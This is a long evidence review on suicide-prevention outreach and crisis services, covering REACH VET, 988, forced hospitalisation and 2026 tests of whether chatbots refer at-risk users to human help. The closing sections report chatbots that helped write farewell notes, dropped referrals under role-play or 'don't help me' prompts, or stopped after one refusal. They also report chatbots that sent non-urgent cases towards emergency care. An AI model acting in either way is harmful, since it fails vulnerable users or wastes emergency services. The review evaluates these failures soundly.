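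This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because nobody randomised people to stop early. Those who stopped may have been at higher risk to begin with, or may have stopped because they had harmed themselves. The effect would also have to be surprisingly large for a few videos and messages. About 43 more people harmed themselves in the skills training group than the usual-care rate would predict. If they were all among the 1,650 who stopped early, the programme would have added 2.6 percentage points to these people's risk, which is as much as the average person's total risk in usual care.

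Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon argued in an editorial that the trial's delivery of the programmes may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them. Simon and Shortreed asked whether researchers had skipped a step, since earlier trials had tested intensive treatment on a few hundred motivated volunteers and this one offered a pared-down version to thousands of people who had not asked for it. A weak programme can explain a lack of benefit, but it can't by itself explain an increase in self-harm.

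The editorial also questioned the choice of patients. In a passage quoted in Gratzer's newsletter on psychiatric research, Stanley and Dixon point out that few participants had a history of self-harm and that most people with suicidal thoughts never act on them. They conclude that the trial was probably too small, and it was certainly too small to detect a modest benefit. Any chatbot company would face the same problem, because most handoffs also begin with a message about suicidal thoughts. If help works only for people at higher risk, the company would have to find them. Care management looked somewhat better among people with a personality disorder or an earlier injury or poisoning, but these were two significant results among 28 subgroup tests, and one or two would be expected by chance.

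The trial's interim safety checks left out health records from people who had declined a programme, because an ethics board had ruled that they could not be used. At the last check, the remaining data crossed the threshold for a possible harm. When the programmers added the people who had declined, the signal dropped below the threshold. People who declined had the lowest risk of self-harm in both programmes, so leaving them out had made the programmes look more dangerous than they were. In San Francisco, Motto also found fewer suicides among patients who refused treatment than among those who accepted it. A chatbot company that left out users who refused a handoff could make a harmless handoff look harmful.

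### REACH VET: a model that flags veterans for outreach

The VA also runs REACH VET, the first American programme to use a tested statistical model to find patients at high risk of suicide and prompt their clinicians to act. Each month, the model calculates each patient's risk from their diagnoses, medication, use of care and earlier suicide attempts, and flags the 0.1% at highest risk at each of 141 VA facilities. A coordinator passes the names to the patients' clinicians, who review each patient's treatment, contact the patient and offer changes such as a safety plan or closer monitoring. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that clinicians reached 32% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 61% in December 2018.

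The programme started everywhere at about the same time, so the researchers had no randomised control group. Comparing veterans before and after the model flagged them would have been misleading, because it gives weight to recent attempts and hospital stays and so tends to flag people near a peak in their risk. McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this through a triple-difference analysis of 173,313 people:

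1. They measured how outcomes changed from the six months before a veteran was flagged to the six months after.
2. They ran the same model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find people it would have flagged. The change in this group shows how much improvement to expect without outreach.
3. Care across the VA may also have changed between the two periods. The researchers therefore looked in both periods at people just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%, who were never part of the programme.

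The table shows the calculation for suicide attempts. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of people with a recorded attempt.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018, with outreach | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| 2014–2015, before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Estimated effect of the programme | | | −2 |

An effect of two percentage points would mean one fewer person with a recorded attempt for every 50 people flagged. Most of the ten-point fall would have happened without the programme, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the programme's effect by counting the whole fall.

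McCarthy and colleagues' main estimate, which adjusts for age and sex, is five points rather than two. This adjustment should hardly affect a comparison of changes, because each person's sex was the same before and after the flag and their age was almost the same. The larger figure probably comes from the statistical model used for the adjustment, so the smaller one is safer to rely on.

Even the two-point effect depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If the VA got better at recording attempts between 2015 and 2017, more veterans would have entered the later group with a recent attempt on record, and recorded attempts would then have fallen more steeply even if the programme had no effect. The estimate would also include the effects of anything else the VA introduced in those years for its highest-risk patients. The researchers tested whether the groups' trends were parallel before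 the flag. The trends in attempts were not, even after the third comparison, although the remaining differences were close to zero. As with the veterans' letters, closer contact with VA staff could also have helped staff learn of more attempts, which would hide part of any benefit.

The changes in care were small. Flagged veterans completed about one extra outpatient appointment for every three people over six months, and the share of appointments they missed fell by one percentage point. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change. Flagged veterans had about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 people. Among those without a recent safety plan, 16.8% got one during the programme, compared with 12.8% of similar people before it. If the programme prevented attempts, it probably did not do so by giving people much more treatment.

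There is no sign that fewer veterans died. Within six months of being flagged, 84 of 30,288 veterans (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) before the programme. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) extended the comparison to people flagged up to June 2021. The hazard ratio for suicide was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at 12 months (interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (interval 0.68 to 1.24). The two-year result is compatible with anything from almost a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. Dent and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would have required about 1.4 million patients.

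They suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods, which could explain why attempts fell and deaths did not. The explanation about lethal methods is reasonable, but the one about sex is less convincing because about 93% of the veterans in both analyses were men, so the fall in attempts must have been largely among men too. Alternatively, the programme may have prevented neither attempts nor deaths, and the fall in attempts may reflect how the VA recorded them.

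Flagging so few people also limits what the programme could achieve. When the VA developed its original model, people in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, but they accounted for only 3% of all suicides. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of the veterans who died by suicide. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who died by suicide, was 0.05%. Preventing every suicide among the people flagged would therefore have left the VA's overall suicide rate almost unchanged. A lower cut-off would catch more of the people who die by suicide, but clinicians would have to contact many more who would have survived anyway.

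### Alerts to doctors at Vanderbilt

A model can also alert a clinician who is about to see the patient. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely ask all patients about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used their records to estimate the chance that they would attempt suicide in the next 30 days. For 596 of 7,732 visits the estimate was at least 2%, and the researchers randomised these visits to one of two kinds of alert. One was a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician. The other was a note about elevated risk in a side panel of the patient's record, where the clinician could overlook it.

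Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the side-panel note. They documented an assessment in 22% and 4% of visits, respectively. The pop-up clearly works better, but the gap may exaggerate its advantage because the same clinicians could see both kinds of alert, and those used to pop-ups may have assumed that a visit without one needed no action. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, twice the rate with the side-panel note. Clinicians also left no record of an assessment in almost half of the pop-up visits in which they had said they would do one.

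The trial measured what doctors did, not whether patients fared better. It had no randomised group without an alert, and Walsh and colleagues state that it was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts. They found no suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after a visit. This is surprising because the model's average risk estimate was above 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Either the model greatly overestimated risk in these clinics, or patients went elsewhere for help that wasn't recorded at Vanderbilt. If the model was wrong, most of the extra conversations were with people in little danger. Each may have taken only a few minutes, but a doctor who keeps finding nothing will probably start to dismiss the alerts.

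Walsh and colleagues knew of no earlier randomised trial of such a system, and later work has not yet filled the gap. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a test of a suicide risk model among behavioural health patients in three large American health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the intervention, each starting at a randomly assigned time, and sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Staff in these health systems usually screen for suicide risk with the PHQ-9, and the process can stop there if a patient skips the questionnaire or denies suicidal thoughts, but a model based on records could still flag that patient. In Spain, López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues (2026) are still developing an alert system for emergency departments, which they describe in *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide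 Risk Screening in Emergency Care*.

### Phone calls to Norway's heaviest gamblers

Gambling companies record every bet, so they can identify customers who lose a lot and see what they do after someone contacts them. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, has written to and phoned heavy spenders since 2015. In a trial published in 2019, Jonsson and colleagues grouped customers from the top 0.5% by annual spending into 1,003 sets of three similar people. They randomly assigned one person in each set to receive a phone call, one to receive a letter and one to receive no contact.

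The outcome was theoretical loss, the amount a customer can expect to lose given what they stake and the house's advantage in each game. It is a better measure of behaviour than actual losses, which also depend on luck. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* gives the results after 12 weeks, and *Reaching Out to Big Losers* gives those after a year.

| Fall in theoretical loss | Phone call | Letter | No contact |
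|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 weeks | 29% | 15% | 3% |
| Over 12 months | 30% | 13% | 7% |

Over the year, theoretical loss fell by 23 percentage points more among customers who got a call, and 6 points more among those who got a letter, than among customers who heard nothing. People who got a call were also more likely to lower the limit on how much they could lose. This is the only study in this section that used software to select people and then randomised them to a conversation, a written message or no contact.

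The size of the effect is less certain. The published one-year curves cover a per-protocol sample of 596 sets, about 59% of those randomised. Most of the missing sets are presumably ones in which the caller did not reach the customer. Leaving out whole sets keeps the three groups the same size but makes them less comparable, because the phone group then contains only people who answered a call from a gambling company, while the other groups also contain people who would not have answered. If the 30% fall comes from this sample, and customers who missed the call behaved like the no-contact group, the fall in the full phone group would be about 21%, still three times the fall without contact.

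Norsk Tipping's records also can't show whether customers moved their betting to another company, and a heavy spender is not necessarily harmed by gambling. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator in Sweden* notes that few studies have examined such calls and that other operators need to repeat the result.

The calls may have worked because they gave people a specific fact and something they could do about it immediately. *Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers* describes what callers do in a similar Swedish programme. They ask permission to continue, tell customers how much they have lost and ask for their thoughts on it. They don't argue with customers who deny having a problem. If customers are willing, the callers discuss loss limits or a voluntary ban and end by asking about future plans.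 In a suicidal crisis there is no equally simple fact to give or setting to change, although a safety plan comes close. So the result suggests that a brief call can change what people do, but it is little evidence of how much a call would reduce self-harm.

### The reThink chatbot

Unlike the studies above, *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined a chatbot, in a setting far from suicide prevention. Since February 2021, people in the UK whose Pornhub searches suggest an interest in child sexual abuse material have seen a warning that refers them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by a child protection charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. In March 2022, a simple chatbot with prewritten answers joined the warning. The evaluation traced how many people went from the chatbot to the helpline.

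| Step, March 2022 to August 2023 | Number | Per million displays |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot appeared | about 2.8 million | |
| The user asked about Stop It Now | 1,656 | 590 |
| The user clicked through to its website | 490 | 175 |
| Helpline staff identified a person who had probably come from reThink | 46 people, 68 contacts | 16 |

Roughly one display in 60,000 led to an identified person contacting the helpline. The true rate per person must be higher, because one person could see the chatbot many times, on several devices or after clearing their browser. Staff identified these callers only from their notes, so they missed anyone who did not mention the chatbot or warning, and may have included some who had seen a different chatbot or warning. Even if the real number of callers were ten times as high, very few of the people who saw this signpost would have contacted the helpline.

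Some callers wanted help to change their behaviour, but others were terrified that the police were coming, and some wanted staff to remove the warning so they could carry on. A few called to waste time or for sexual gratification. Counting contacts would therefore overstate how many people the helpline had a chance to help.

Part of the loss was avoidable. People used the chatbot most at around 10 pm, after the helpline had closed. The helpline was also closed at weekends, and its live chat ran mostly in the mornings. About four in five users chose from buttons instead of typing, but the chatbot responded appropriately in only half of the typed conversations that the evaluators examined. The evaluators recommend letting the chatbot transfer people straight to a live chat with a human.

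The evaluation also examined whether reThink reduced the searches themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that helped develop the chatbot, states on its page *reThink Chatbot evaluation* that the chatbot "has led to a decrease" in them. The share of searches that triggered the warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021, when Pornhub showed only the warning, to 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running. It was 0.088% in July 2023, when the site had temporarily switched the chatbot off.

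A before-and-after study can show that searches fell, but not why. Users may have learned which words triggered the warning, or gone to other sites. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning began and no comparison with another country. The rise in searches when the chatbot was switched off is better evidence than the long-term trend, because its timing is harder to explain in other ways. But the site had also changed the warning's wording twice in the previous two months. The difference between the two Julys without the chatbot was also about two-thirds as large as the difference between July 2021 and July 2022, so searches could change considerably for other reasons. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share did not differ significantly from its level before the chatbot's launch, although that period was short.

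Scanlan and colleagues also found that 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, which they interpret as a sign that people stopped making the searches that trigger it. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many of these sessions would have contained a second such search if there had been no warning. They also found that single warnings tended to come early in a session. This would be expected even if the warning deterred nobody, because in 37% of all sessions with a warning, the search that triggered it was the user's first action.

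Contact with a human can hardly explain the fall in searches, since staff identified 46 callers in 18 months, while thousands of searches triggered the warning every day. If reThink did deter people, nearly all of the effect must have come from the message on the screen.

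## What happens to people who reach a crisis line, the police or a hospital

A handoff can do no more good than the service that receives the user. In the United States that service is usually 988, a network of more than 200 local crisis centres that people can call, text or message online. It replaced a ten-digit number in July 2022. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that monthly contacts have more than doubled since then and have often approached or exceeded 700,000 since late 2025.

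### How often does 988 answer?

If a user calls a crisis line on a chatbot's advice and nobody answers, the handoff has failed. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives monthly figures from July 2022 to September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | rose from 83% to 90% | between 82% and 100% | between 70% and 99% |
| Average wait | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
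| Wait before a national backup centre takes over | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Calling is the most dependable way to reach a crisis line. Texts and chats are dependable in most months but much less so when demand jumps, as it did in June and July 2024. Text conversations also last longer, which keeps counsellors from taking new ones. People who have been typing to a chatbot may find it easier to text than to call, so the less dependable routes could matter more for them.

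The more recent figures in 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) cover only calls. The state totals add up to about 500,000 calls in one month. Local centres answered 86%, callers hung up first on 9%, and the other 5% went to backup centres, whose counsellors know less about services near the caller. Texas centres answered 68% of calls, the lowest rate of any state, after an average wait of 49 seconds, and 19% of callers hung up. Rhode Island's centres answered 99%, after an average of 1.6 seconds. Staff shortages probably explain some of the gap, since about three in four centres reported them in a 2025 survey that KFF cites.

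Callers sometimes change their minds or lose the connection, so an abandoned call doesn't always mean that the line failed. But the count leaves out people who hang up before choosing a service from a menu.

### Do callers feel better because of the call?

Most people who reach a crisis line seem to feel better by the end of the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of easy-to-reach services, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, including three of the line that became 988 and one of the Veterans Crisis Line. All nine reported less suicidal distress after the call.

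Madelyn Gould's team at Columbia University published one of the best-known studies in 2007. The team assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres during their calls. Callers were less suicidal by the end of the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease over the following weeks. But only 380 of them were interviewed again, and the study had no comparison group.

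The missing comparison group matters because people tend to call when they feel worst, and many would have felt better weeks later without the call. This regression to the mean is probably also why suicide attempts fell steeply among the highest-risk veterans before REACH VET existed.

Regression to the mean explains improvement over several weeks better than improvement during a call, because few crises would pass on their own in the 15 minutes a typical call lasts. However, callers may tell a kind counsellor they feel better just to be polite, and those who hang up angrily usually don't report how they feel at the end.

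Gould's team later ran a trial that partly addresses this problem. They randomised the order in which 17 centres trained their counsellors in a method called ASIST, and observers listened to about 1,500 calls. Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor ended the call less depressed, less suicidal and more hopeful than callers who spoke to an untrained one. Crises that pass by themselves would not pass more often when the counsellor was trained, so what the counsellor does must make some difference to how the caller feels. The trial did not show whether fewer callers later attempted suicide.

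Much less is known about what happens to callers later. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that followed callers for about a week to four years. Most compared a single group before and after the call, and only one was a randomised trial.

Some centres also ring callers back in the following days or weeks. In a 2018 study by Gould's team, about 80% of the people interviewed said these calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This can't be literally true of so many people, because most people at high risk survive anyway. The answers show that people valued the calls, and perhaps that they felt safer, but not how many deaths the calls prevented. The randomised trials of calls after a suicide attempt found smaller and less certain benefits, and the letters to Veterans Crisis Line callers had no detectable effect on attempts.

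### Suicide deaths since the launch of 988

Two studies published in 2026 looked for an effect of 988 on deaths and reached opposite conclusions. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes one of them, which Vishal Patel and two colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA. They used death records going back to 1999 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. The actual number was 35,529, which is 11% lower than the projected 39,901.

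With a projection like this, anything else that lowered suicides after mid-2022 would be counted as an effect of 988. Patel's team found that young people's suicides did not fall in the same way in England, which had no similar launch, and that the result held when they left the pandemic years out of the projection. Among Americans aged 65 or over, who are less likely to use the line, suicides were 4.5% below projection. This smaller fall fits with 988 having helped the young, but something other than the line could also have been reducing suicides at all ages.

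The team also compared states. Young people's suicides were 18.2% below projection in the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%), and 10.6% below in the ten where calls grew least (by 24%). On these figures, deaths did not fall steadily further as calls grew, although the gap between the two groups makes it look as if they did. Nationally, suicides were 11.0% below projection. The ten states with the most growth have about a sixth of the US population, so the fall in the thirty states in between must have been only about 9%, less than in the states where calls grew least. The separate projections may not add up exactly, so this estimate is rough. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, adds that states where the line grew fastest may also have been spending more on other kinds of suicide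 prevention.

The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. According to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026), fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. If the same share of the young people who would otherwise have died had used it, the line would have had to save more than half of those users to reduce deaths by 11%. Young adults use 988 more than other people do, but even if a third of those who would otherwise have died had used it, it would have had to save one in three of those users.

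In *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) used a difference-in-differences design to compare states by how many calls they had left unanswered locally before the launch. The states with many more unanswered calls had the most to gain from the new federal money. They started answering more of their calls, but their suicide deaths did not fall detectably compared with other states. Hansen and colleagues write that their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest reductions in the short run.

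This design is more convincing than a national projection because nationwide changes cancel out. For the same reason, it can't detect a benefit that every state shared, such as having a number people can remember in a crisis. Some calls that local centres missed would also have reached a backup centre, so the study partly compares local counsellors with distant ones. Its findings are still hard to reconcile with the idea that 988 caused most of the fall among young people. The trend since then doesn't help settle the question. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reports that suicide deaths at all ages fell from 2022 to 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts with 988 continued to grow.

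### Emergency services sent without consent

Counsellors at 988 rarely send emergency services without the person's consent, according to a 2024 white paper that Scientific American mentions. The US government has said that under 2% of contacts involve emergency services, with or without consent. However, at 700,000 contacts a month, even 1% would be 7,000 a month.

The share is much higher among callers in the greatest danger. In 2016, Gould's team published a study of 491 calls in which counsellors at eight centres had judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. If a chatbot passed on only its most worrying users, they would be more like these callers than like the average caller.

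The journalist Rob Wipond has collected accounts from people who called a helpline in confidence, only for police to come to their door and take them to hospital against their will. Trans Lifeline, an American helpline run by transgender people, refuses to call emergency services without the caller's consent, partly because of experiences like these. Such accounts show that sending emergency services can do serious harm, but they don't show how often it does, since people who were grateful for it have less reason to contact a journalist.

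One study of hospital patients also found that those who felt coerced into admission were more likely to attempt suicide afterwards, though staff may have put more pressure on the patients who were most ill. Scientific American reports that many respondents in a recent survey about 988 worried about forced hospitalisation, which may keep some of them from calling.

### A natural experiment in Allegheny County

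The best evidence on forced hospital stays comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Typically, a relative or friend who is worried about someone calls a county hotline. If an official there finds the report serious enough, police take the person to an emergency department, where a doctor has two hours to decide whether mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. If the doctor decides it does, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, or longer with a court's approval.

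Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, studied 16,630 people aged 18 to 64 who went through this evaluation for the first time between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78% of them. Simply comparing the hospitalised patients with those who went home would be misleading, because doctors try to keep the people in most danger. Randomising patients would solve this but would be unethical, as Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy point out in their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*.

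The researchers instead used the way patients were assigned to doctors. A doctor who finished with one patient took the next most urgent one on the list, so chance largely determined which doctor a patient saw. Hospitalisation rates varied widely, from 64% for a doctor near the lenient end of the range to 93% for one near the strict end. The researchers found that patients' characteristics did not predict how strict a doctor they got.

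Suppose a strict and a lenient doctor each see 1,000 similar patients:

1. The strict doctor hospitalises 930 of them and the lenient doctor 640.
2. About 640 patients in each group would go to hospital under either doctor, and 70 would go home under either.
3. Any difference in outcomes between the two groups must therefore come from the other 290, whose cases are borderline.
4. If three more of the strict doctor's patients die, hospitalisation has raised the risk of death among the 290 by 3/290, or about one percentage point.

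The analysis covered 424 doctors and compared only patients who came to the same hospital at similar times. About 43% of cases were borderline. The table shows estimated outcomes for the borderline patients within three months of their evaluation.

| Borderline cases | If released | If hospitalised |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

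At face value, hospitalisation led to one extra death for every 100 borderline patients and one extra person charged with a violent crime for every 38. The study combines suicide and overdose into one outcome, so it doesn't show how many of the extra deaths were suicides. Deaths this soon after an evaluation are also rare, so the doubling of the death rate is a rough estimate.

A hospital stay might do harm by disrupting people's lives. Patients' earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the following quarter, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year. They did not get more outpatient care afterwards. Lost income can't be the whole explanation, because deaths also rose among people held for five days or less, whose earnings did not fall significantly.

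The method assumes that a doctor affects a patient's later risk only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. Emanuel and colleagues defend this by pointing out that other doctors treat the patient on the ward. That is a good answer for patients who are admitted, but not for those who go home. A doctor who releases more people may also be better at calming them or arranging help, and the study would then wrongly attribute the benefit of that skill to avoiding hospital.

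The result does not apply to clear-cut cases. If every doctor would hospitalise a certain kind of patient, the researchers have no released patients of that kind to compare them with. Hospitalisation could prevent deaths in this group while causing deaths among borderline patients. That would also fit the simple comparison of everyone hospitalised with everyone released, which found no significant difference in deaths. Which patients count as borderline also depends on the place. Allegheny's doctors hospitalise an unusually high share of the people they evaluate, perhaps partly because of a fatal shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Some of their borderline patients might be obvious candidates for release elsewhere. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that the county overuses involuntary hospitalisation, but warn against inferring that the practice does more harm than good in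 general.

### The case for emergency dispatch

The Allegheny study did not test dispatch, because everyone in it had already reached an emergency department, including the patients who went home. Someone who has taken an overdose may need an ambulance to survive, whether or not a psychiatric ward would help them later.

Defenders also argue that the impulse to die is often brief. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that most people who attempt suicide have planned it only very briefly, so keeping someone safe for a few hours could save their life. The psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who were stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. By 1978, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Some of them might not have jumped anyway, but the figure contradicts the belief that people stopped by force will kill themselves later.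 People who call a crisis line have usually not fully decided to die.

Emanuel and colleagues also made a rough test of what happens when police bring someone in. Each official who answered the county hotline approved an evaluation for between 73% and 95% of reports, and chance determined which official took a call. Approval had no significant effect on deaths or violent crime. The estimates leaned towards harm but were too imprecise to support dispatch in borderline cases or rule it out.

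The argument for dispatch is therefore strongest when an attempt is already under way. 988's policy allows dispatch without consent in that situation and in one other, imminent risk, which a counsellor has to judge from a conversation with a stranger. Doctors in Allegheny often disagreed about how dangerous a situation was even with the patient in front of them, so some cases a counsellor considers clear-cut will really be borderline.

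## What happens when a chatbot refers someone to human help

Crisis lines can only help people who contact them. In 2026, many researchers tested whether chatbots refer people to such help, but far fewer have measured whether people act on a referral. No study seems to have followed users after a chatbot referred them and compared them with similar users who got no referral.

### Do chatbots refer people at risk?

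When someone says plainly that they are thinking of suicide, current chatbots almost always refer them to human help. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 and found a referral in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. Nearly all of these referrals included a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The chatbots also asked about the user's safety in 73% of first replies.

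Earlier tests were less encouraging. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers found in searches up to the end of 2025. Chatbots often took several turns to refer someone, and they did worst when the risk was moderate or the user only hinted at it. No chatbot suggested, unprompted, that the user put guns, medication or sharp objects out of reach. Chatbots have probably improved, but the September test was also easier. Even its mildest opening messages, such as "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up", left little doubt that the user was at risk.

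Chatbots still do worse when users only hint at their distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic, with 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, but the models in general handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide, but most would still help with a task such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

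A chatbot can also recognise a crisis but give an incomplete referral. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a project of the data company Scale AI, ran 718 conversations three times on each of 25 models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and the criteria for a good reply to each, and a panel of three language models judged which criteria each reply met. Weighted by importance, the best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, the median model 71.4%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%.

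In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis, it missed at least one "resource action" that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service or safety step. A much smaller share of users got no referral. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of the cases with a missing action, and most offered a way to reach a human. Applying the sample's proportions to all the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis gives these rough figures.

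| What the model did after recognising the crisis | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Took every resource action the clinicians specified | 65% |
| Missed at least one, but offered a route to human help in its final reply | 29% |
| Offered a route only in an earlier reply | 4% |
| Never offered a route to human help | 2% |

These figures leave out the roughly one-third of conversations in which a model failed at least one criterion for recognising the crisis. Some of those users may have got no referral. In other cases the model may have recognised the crisis and still failed, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the user's distress or can just respond to it.

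Rein and colleagues also found that models did no better as the danger became more immediate. The average score was 70.0% when the simulated user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when they were already acting on it. One model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. It did so in about a third of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

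Another safeguard appears to have had a similar fault. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public health guidance, is supposed to show a banner for the 988 crisis line to users with suicidal thoughts. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the tool's first independent safety evaluation, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the researchers found the tool was less likely to refer users to 988 when they gave a specific plan for harming themselves than when they gave no details, even though a specific plan is usually a reason for more concern. Medical Brief quotes OpenAI's reply that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool, and that the company keeps updating the model. This is a reasonable objection to using the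 study to estimate how often the banner fails in practice, but it doesn't explain why describing a plan would make the banner less likely to appear.

Chatbots overrate urgency much more often than they underrate it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked each chatbot how soon the person in each of 112 fictional psychiatric cases needed care. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and in all 23 they still advised an assessment within two days. Of their 786 errors overall, 763 were too urgent. Excessive caution is the safer mistake for any one person, but it sends people who don't need emergency services to them and may teach users to ignore the advice. The test was also easier than real life, because each chatbot received every relevant fact in a message that was typically more than 500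 words long.

### Where the referral appears and what can suppress it

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them small, with 840 short messages based on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. When a message implied suicidal thoughts, nearly every reply included a referral, but the models recommended different kinds of help. GPT-5-Mini always gave a helpline and rarely suggested a mental health professional, while Llama-3.1-8B suggested professionals more often than helplines.

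On average, the helpline number came two-thirds of the way through the reply. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 885 words before giving one. Someone in acute distress may not read that far. Nearly all the helplines were in the United States, England, Canada or Australia, so a user elsewhere might have had nobody to call.

Role play had a much larger effect. Benson and colleagues told the models to play popular characters from Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional personalities. Referrals of all kinds fell in all eight models, by more than half in most of them, and fell significantly even for the most severe messages. Instructions such as "Don't try to help me" also reduced referrals in nearly every model. Sophie Rottenberg's prompt to ChatGPT combined a role with a similar instruction.

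A model playing a role can't easily tell whether the user's despair is part of the story. But Benson and colleagues point out that mental health first aid guidelines, which teach ordinary people to help someone in distress, recommend gently offering resources even to people who seem not to want them. By that standard, a request not to help isn't a good reason to withhold a phone number.

None of these tests included anyone who was at risk. A simulated user can't call a helpline or feel better afterwards, so the tests can show that a chatbot fails to refer people, but not that its referrals help them. *Chatbot Safety*, by the psychiatrist Thomas Insel, describes a study of 20,000 real conversations by Slingshot, the company behind the mental health chatbot Ash. Clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations that the company's safety filter had missed, and Ash had given an appropriate crisis response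 in 77 of them. This is reassuring about Ash's responses, but it does not show what the users did next.

### When the user says no

Many people refuse a first offer of help, so Nepal and colleagues also tested what happened after a refusal. Their simulated user turned down every referral, up to ten times, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

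The chatbots behaved almost identically until the first refusal, then differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, continuing through an average of only 0.01. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots gave up after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five available comparisons between consecutive versions of a chatbot, the newer version gave up sooner.

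More persistence is not necessarily better. After the subject changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, though it kept referring the user to help in almost every conversation. The Claude models stopped recommending outside help but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing. GPT-5.6 Luna persisted through an average of 8.17 refusals and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed. Nobody knows which of these approaches would lead more people to accept help.

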